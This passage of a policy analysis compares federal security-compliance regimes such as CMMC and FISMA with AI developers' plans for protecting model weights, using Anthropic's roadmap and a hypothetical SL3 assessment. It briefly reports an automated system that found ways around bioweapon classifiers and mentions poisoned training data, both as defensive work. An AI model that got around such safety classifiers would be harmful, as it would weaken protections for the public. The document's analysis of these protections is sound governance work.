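| Weakness | No current gap. The project is research into future attackers |
| Owner | None named |
| Resources | No cost. In May it moved resources to another goal |
| Scheduled completion date | May 15, 2026, for the first phase |
| Milestones | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines, then decide on next steps within two weeks |
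| Changes to milestones | September 30, 2026 |
| Source | None |
| Status | "Broadly achieved" |

Anthropic announced the delay on May 5, ten days before the deadline, and said it wanted to put the resources into leveling up, which it expected to improve safety more. This was sensible, because a prototype doesn't stop a thief who can get in through an ordinary weakness. Anthropic also kept the original date in its archive, as OMB requires of agencies.

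The final result is harder to judge. Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it needed and begun to implement them. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls", which the original project description included. The first phase required only the list and the estimates, so the company could fairly call that phase finished. The log doesn't include the estimates.

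In one respect the work went further than expected. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It set no date for this plan, which replaced a project with a specific date.

In the second project, Anthropic wanted to prove that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker couldn't secretly replace or alter the model. It built a prototype by September 30, as promised. It also began signing all its internal model traffic and found one harmless fault through the signatures.

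### Promises kept, missed, revised and impossible to check

The next table sorts Anthropic's main promises by outcome. A few concern other kinds of safety, but they show how the company treats its own deadlines.

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects by April 1, 2026 | Reported two under way on April 2 | Kept |
| Build a prototype for verifying a model's weights by September 30, 2026 | Built | Kept |
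| Beat outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards by January 1, 2027 | Done on October 6, 2026 | Kept early |
| Test models for dangerous abilities every three months | Three days late in 2024 | Missed |
| Protect Claude with bioweapon classifiers from May 2025 | Off on the feedback platforms until April 2026 | Missed in part |
| Finish the first phase on isolated networks by May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | Revised |
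| Hold back dangerous models until safeguards are adequate | Dropped in February 2026 | Revised |
| Be "highly protected" against most thieves | Anthropic judges that it is | Impossible to check |
| Resolve exceptions to ASL-3 controls | No published count | Impossible to check |

The goal that Anthropic met early had the clearest test. The company offers rewards to outsiders who find ways around its bioweapon classifiers, and wanted an internal method that did at least as well. It tried an automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. An outsider with the data could repeat the comparison without having to interpret a word like "broadly".

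After missing the testing deadline, Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. But an organization that extends every deadline it misses will eventually meet its deadlines without working any faster.

Anthropic removes some goals without calling them missed. One goal, due on October 1, 2026, was to check systematically that it trained its models according to their published principles. On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had done most of the work but had tested its own arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running one of the promised checks because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then removed the goal. The explanation is candid, and dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but a count of missed goals would leave this one out.

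Outsiders can't check the promises that matter most for the security of model weights. Anthropic has good reason to hide the details, since a list of its gaps would help a thief. OMB had the same concern about agencies' plans, but OMB, the inspectors general and Congress could still see much of what the public couldn't. The question is who has similar access to AI developers' plans.

### Who sees behind the redactions

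Anthropic gives the full roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Under Anthropic's rules, the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

However, a missed goal isn't a breach, because the goals aren't commitments. An employee could still report that the company had concealed a failure or left it out of a risk report. The False Claims Act likewise punishes false statements more than missed deadlines, but it rewards whistleblowers, while Anthropic's policy only protects them from retaliation.

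About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its security works. It has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund concluded that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework" in the meantime.

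The reviews can be worthwhile when they happen. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluation organization METR concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had seen some non-public material and was free to disagree in public. Its review didn't cover weight security, but somebody could examine the list of ASL-3 exceptions in the same way.

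### What outside rules add

Governments have begun to require some of this reporting. According to Williams and Freund, voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter spells out the AI Act's duties, also calls for reports. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's risk reports contained broadly the same kind of information.

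A template from METR (2025) shows what a framework written for the EU code might include. It has sections on security measures, independent outside assessors and estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk. The timelines could serve as deadlines for security upgrades. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in March, it has in effect said that its stronger security should be ready by then.

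Anthropic covers its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its dated security goals in a separate, voluntary roadmap. Zvi wondered whether the company had avoided firm commitments so that it couldn't violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act. He offered no evidence, and Anthropic gives other reasons, but companies do have that incentive wherever a regulator can hold them to what they publish.

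## Whether the same rules could govern AI developers' unfinished security

A rule like CMMC's could work for many gaps that keep an AI developer below RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders. It would have to exclude any gap that gives one person a direct way to copy the model weights. It would suit SL4 and SL5 less well, because some of their measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. These conclusions, like the verdicts in the example below, are inferences from how the federal regimes work, not descriptions of a rule that any government or developer has adopted.

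### A hypothetical SL3 assessment

Suppose a rule requires SL3 security for a certain AI model, and an outside assessor examines the developer on March 1, 2027. The developer wants to offer the model to customers before finishing the security work. Nevo and colleagues list 40 measures for SL3, beyond those in SL1 and SL2. The assessor finds that the developer has all the SL1 and SL2 measures in place and 33 of the 40 for SL3.

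| Missing measure | What the assessor finds | Defer it? | Deadline | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access that makes copying hard | A debugging tool lets 30 researchers read the weights directly | No | Before any credit | Try to read the weights from a researcher's account |
| Strict control of sensitive changes | An engineer can approve her own changes to the code that guards the weights | No | Before any credit | Try to approve one's own change |
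| Dedicated machines | The weights share machines with less secure programs | Yes | 180 days, or sooner if a more capable model arrives | Inspect the new machines and search the old ones for copies |
| Integrity checks | Nobody compares the security software with a trusted copy | Yes | 30 days | Alter a harmless file and wait for the alarm |
| Searches for hidden devices | Staff search every quarter instead of every month | Yes | 30 days | Hide a device before a search |
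| Decoys | There are no traps such as fake weights | Yes | 90 days | Open a decoy |
| Security staff | 4 percent of employees instead of 5 | Yes | 180 days | Check who was hired and what they do |

The first gap is realistic. Nevo and colleagues noted that popular software for debugging models, and for studying how they work inside, gives users full access to the weights. The developer could close the gap in an afternoon by switching the tool off, though 30 people would lose a way of working. Alternatively, it could let them keep using the tool on an isolated network, in a room where storage devices are banned. The developer could therefore comply with a rule against deferring this gap, but it would have to give up some convenience until it had built a safer tool.

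Moving the weights to dedicated machines takes longer, because the developer has to obtain the machines and transfer its work. The 180-day deadline comes from CMMC, and the shorter deadlines are rough estimates of how much work each repair needs. Decoys may not need a deadline, because many of the experts RAND consulted thought them ineffective. The developer could reasonably ask for a formal risk acceptance instead.

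The automatic screen lock and the visitor log, the two examples that recur throughout the federal regimes, could not be deferred under the hypothetical rule. RAND places the screen lock in SL1 and the visitor log in SL2, and the rule, like CMMC's Level 3, requires the lower levels to be met in full.

### How the verdict changes with the limit

The table applies three kinds of limit to the same seven gaps, one at a time.

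| Limit | Version used here | What the developer must fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap | At least 80 percent of the 40 measures, or 32 | Nothing |
| Severity cut-off | No gap that by itself lets one person copy the weights | The debugging tool and the self-approval |
| Exclusion list | No gap in how the developer stores the weights or controls access to them | The debugging tool, the self-approval and the shared machines |

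Under the cap, the developer qualifies with one measure to spare, even though 30 researchers can copy the weights. Its other 33 measures don't make up for that. Nevo and colleagues warn that investment against one kind of attack "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another", but under a total score, it would. The score would also depend on how RAND happened to divide its list. One of the 40 measures covers all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and another is a single decoy program.

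The severity cut-off gives a better result in this case, but it requires someone to rate how serious each gap is. RAND's list has no point values, and its experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. A developer rating its own gaps could argue that its 30 researchers are trustworthy and call the debugging tool a minor gap. The assessor should rate the gaps, or check the developer's ratings before they count.

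The exclusion list leaves less room for dispute than the severity cut-off, but it bars the shared machines even if the developer has separated its programs well. The developer may therefore wait months for permission it would have received within days under the severity cut-off.

Both the cut-off and the list would also let the developer postpone integrity checks, device searches and decoys all at once, even though all three are ways of noticing an intruder. An assessor with discretion could insist on one of them first. The Pentagon had good reason to avoid such discretion, since it had to deal with tens of thousands of contractors. Only 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by March 2026, so an assessor could consider each company's gaps together. A short exclusion list, with a right to refuse dangerous combinations, would probably suit AI developers better than CMMC's numerical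 rules.

RAND's list would need work before anyone could enforce it. Nevo and colleagues describe their levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expect to correct them over time.

### Who checks the repairs

In the hypothetical, an outside assessor would repeat the tests in the last column of the first table. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system that could supply such assessors. Auditors would use secure access to nonpublic information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole organization, including models used only internally.

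The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon, and they say the top two are not yet feasible.

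An assessor who accepted a screenshot as proof that the debugging tool was off would be trusting the company. Trying to read the weights from a researcher's account requires more access and less trust, so the hypothetical closeout would probably be at the second level or above.

Brundage and colleagues also propose protecting auditors' independence. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and a separate body that could take away an auditor's accreditation. CMMC contractors choose and pay their own outside assessors, so these proposals address a weakness that an AI version of CMMC would otherwise have.

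The proposal's eight design principles cover how to audit a developer but don't set a time limit for repairing what an auditor finds. A plan of action could give each repair an owner and a due date, and an audit of this kind could provide evidence that the repair worked.

### What should lapse

A defense contractor that misses its deadline can't win new contracts that require the status. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be having to withdraw its model from customers. But the weights would still be on the shared machines, where a thief could reach them as easily as before. A regulator might also hesitate to cut off so many customers, as FedRAMP might with a large cloud provider.

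A better penalty would reduce the exposure. If the developer failed its closeout on August 28, it would have to move the model's weights to isolated storage except where it needed them to serve customers, delete spare copies, and cut the number of people with access. It also couldn't bring a more capable model into the same environment until it passed a new assessment.

Suppose the new machines are working by then, but the assessor finds a forgotten copy of the weights on an old machine. The developer fails despite having done nearly all the work. This is harsh but reasonable, since a thief needs only one copy and will go for the least protected one.

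### Stolen weights and stolen defense data

The Pentagon lets contractors postpone some safeguards even though nobody can recall stolen weapon designs. That stolen model weights can't be recalled either is therefore not enough, on its own, to rule out provisional credit for AI developers.

A clearer difference is how much a thief needs to use what he has stolen. A thief with the drawings of an aircraft part still has to make the part, while one with a model's weights needs computers and a description of the model's structure, which Nevo and colleagues think he might be able to work out from the weights. In 2024 they estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The contrast has exceptions, since a document that describes a weakness in a weapon is useful to an enemy as soon as he reads it.

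A single theft of model weights takes the whole product, while a defense contractor's secrets may be spread over thousands of files and several suppliers. Each gap in the developer's security is therefore more dangerous, but the defense is easier to organize because, as RAND points out, a developer can keep weights in a few central places.

The size of the weights helps too. One option Nevo and colleagues give for SL3 is to let researchers run any code on a secure system but limit its total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. An intruder who used the entire allowance for 180 days would leave with about half a percent of the weights. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, because a thief could take a less precise copy or only some of the model. If it were a tenth, the intruder would still have only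 about 5 percent of what he needed.

Under the looser limit in the earlier example, copying the whole model took 200 hours, so copying a useful tenth would take 20 hours. No practical repair deadline is shorter than that. A tight output limit therefore lets a developer postpone fixing some other gaps more safely, and it is the control the developer should be least willing to postpone.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about restricting output. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would cause little disruption, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Restricting output also would not stop a thief who walks out with a disk.

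The most important difference is who accepts the risk. When the Pentagon gives a contractor 180 days, it risks its own information. Under FISMA, a federal official signs for the risk and is accountable for it. An AI developer that gives itself more time accepts a risk on behalf of anyone a stolen model might harm. For the credit to mean the same thing, an outside official would have to decide whether to allow the extra time, even if the developer wrote the plan and paid for the repairs.

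### Deadlines when models change quickly

The leading AI model can change several times within CMMC's 180 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that the lead on its capabilities index had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model led for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change nearly four times in 180 days. The exact figure may shift, because on November 4, 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new method for calculating the index.

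The lead often passes from one company to another, so the figure doesn't show how often a single developer introduces new weights. It still illustrates the problem. An official who allows a gap for 180 days is considering the developer's current model, but by the end of that period the developer may be using the same unfinished defenses to protect a much more dangerous one.

The best reply is to set two deadlines, a calendar date and the arrival of the next model, and enforce whichever comes first. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical plans to move a more capable model onto the shared machines on June 10. With only the calendar deadline, the new weights could stay there for 79 days, until August 28. With both deadlines, the developer has to finish the dedicated machines before June 10 or keep the new model somewhere else.

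Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held. A new release or a serious incident would also lead to another review. An assessor granting provisional credit could likewise record the assumption that the shared machines hold no more capable model.

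The rule would work better if it applied when a model's new weights first enter the environment with the security gap, because the public release is too late. The weights already exist during training and internal testing, and Nevo and colleagues want developers to protect them in both stages. Starting from the release would also reward a developer that kept a powerful model to itself for a year.

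Developers could still avoid the trigger by describing each new model as a small update, so the rule would need a measurable threshold, such as a score on a named test of dangerous abilities. Existing promises don't always have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0 percent on a criterion that asks for quantitative security thresholds. In that framework, the developer promised stronger security "if and when" it saw evidence of certain abilities. The protections would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states, but the developer could decide what counted as difficult and when the protection against states was due.

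### Upgrades that still need research

A developer can estimate when it will finish installing a product that a supplier already sells, but it can't honestly estimate when it will finish a safeguard that nobody has invented.

One SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts the weights and no other program can read them. Nevo and colleagues included it with the words "when available". They also wanted protection against physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips didn't offer in 2024. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found that commercial designs still weren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, and a developer can't influence a design after the supplier has settled it. A developer that writes a completion date such as "December 31, 2027" in its plan is therefore guessing when its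 supplier will finish.

Some SL5 problems are harder still. The draft standard calls the reliable detection of malicious training data an open research problem. Until somebody solves it, developers would have to isolate incoming data, have people review it, and fund research. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against the most capable states. If nobody can, developers might have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

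Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present path will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

Published proposals deal with this by dividing the work into stages. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard, wants AI developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and others, therefore starts with the slowest work, such as constructing secure buildings and ordering hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort toward the same goal. RAND's report similarly advises an organization that has to climb several levels within a few years to begin the slow measures while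 it is still completing the easier ones.

The task force's six months are almost exactly CMMC's 180 days, but they come after years of preparation. A plan of action could also separate preparation from the final changes. The developer would commit to dates for the parts it controls, such as finishing a building or completing a test of a new chip, and an assessor would check each one. The 180-day period for the final changes would begin only after the preparation had passed inspection.

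This is a good way to manage the work, but it shouldn't earn credit for protection that the developer doesn't have. A half-built secure facility doesn't protect the model's weights. If nobody can say when a missing safeguard will exist, permission to hold the model without it has no end date and amounts to a risk acceptance. An accountable official could still grant one, for instance because a less careful rival already had an equally dangerous model. Otherwise the developer would have to delay training the model or keep it isolated from everything that would make it useful.

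Most of this difficulty does not arise at SL3. None of the seven gaps in the hypothetical depends on new science, so the developer can set a realistic completion date for each.

### Standards that developers can rewrite

A defense contractor can't remove a gap by changing the requirement, but an AI developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in May 2025.

A simple remedy is to hold the developer to the version of the standard in force on the day of the assessment. The developer could make its rules stricter at any time, but any weaker wording would take effect only after the closeout. In the hypothetical, the developer couldn't decide in July that shared machines were acceptable. It could still ask for a risk acceptance, and if somebody granted one, the record would show it.

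This could lock in a bad requirement, because security advice for AI changes quickly. If researchers showed in May that decoys were worthless, the developer would still have to spend money on them or ask for an exception. That seems a small burden for a rule that lasts only a few months at a time.

An outside standard would be a stronger remedy, but the candidates aren't ready. RAND wrote its security levels as a guide. The SL5 draft builds on NIST's SP 800-53, but it is a first version and covers only the highest level. NIST has been preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, but organizations don't have to use them.

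Outside standards can change as well. FedRAMP dropped its ban on High risks from its rules for new applicants, and the Pentagon suspended outside assessments in a single day. But those changes applied to every company at once, whereas a developer can rewrite its own policy when it is about to fail to meet it.

### Plans that would help an attacker

If the developer in the hypothetical published its plan in March, thieves would learn that its weights were on shared machines and that nobody was checking the security software. They would also know from the completion dates how long they had.

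The developer could show the full plan to the assessor and a regulator and publish only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for audit reports, with the full version going to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. OMB was similarly cautious with agencies' plans in 2001.

A useful public summary for the hypothetical developer could be very short and would not show a thief where the gaps are. In mid-March it might report five deferred gaps, none overdue, no changed dates, and the assessor's name. By September readers could see whether the number of gaps had fallen or the dates had moved. The summary should also give the number of risk acceptances, because otherwise the developer could reduce its count of open gaps by accepting the risks instead of fixing the gaps.

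Confidentiality makes assessors a new target, because one who works for several developers would hold a list of each developer's weaknesses. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself, and an assessor would have to meet the same standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could read the most sensitive information only on the developer's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would then have to trust the auditors without being able to inspect their work, which makes their independence more important.

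### Routes into law

US law already connects CMMC to model weights. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The act became law on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the framework covers model weights, source code, and the data and methods used to develop a system. The framework must address theft, and the Pentagon must build it as "an extension or augmentation" of its existing frameworks, including CMMC. The law firm Freshfields read this as Congress endorsing CMMC as the natural platform for AI security rules.

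If the Pentagon carried over CMMC's rule on plans of action unchanged, a developer could sell it a model while holding a conditional status, which lasts up to 180 days. The existing point values would be a poor guide to which gaps a developer could fix later, because the Pentagon wrote them for networks that hold sensitive documents. It would need to decide how many points a missing output limit or an untracked copy of the weights was worth. The act gives the Pentagon some freedom to do this, since it requires the Pentagon to tailor the requirements by weighing costs against benefits.

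CMMC has become a less stable foundation since Congress chose it. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that CMMC's second phase was suspended just weeks before a report to Congress on how the Pentagon secures its AI was due on August 31, 2026. It added that an executive order of June 2 rejected a new licensing regime for AI development. For now, that rejection makes procurement a more likely route than a general license to hold dangerous models.

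The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, but enforcement was to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The grace period was meant to let developers work with the EU's AI Office on meeting the standard. Unlike a conditional status under CMMC, it applied no matter how many gaps a company had.

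Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the law. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes this as a strong incentive to sign. The EU could make the presumption conditional for a developer with unfinished security measures, and withdraw it if an assessor found the measures still unfinished at the deadline.

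A rule based on Pentagon purchases would cover fewer models, because a developer could sell the Pentagon an older model and keep its most capable one for its own research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* predicts that internal research will become a growing source of the leading models' value, so the Pentagon might never buy the models whose weights are most worth stealing.
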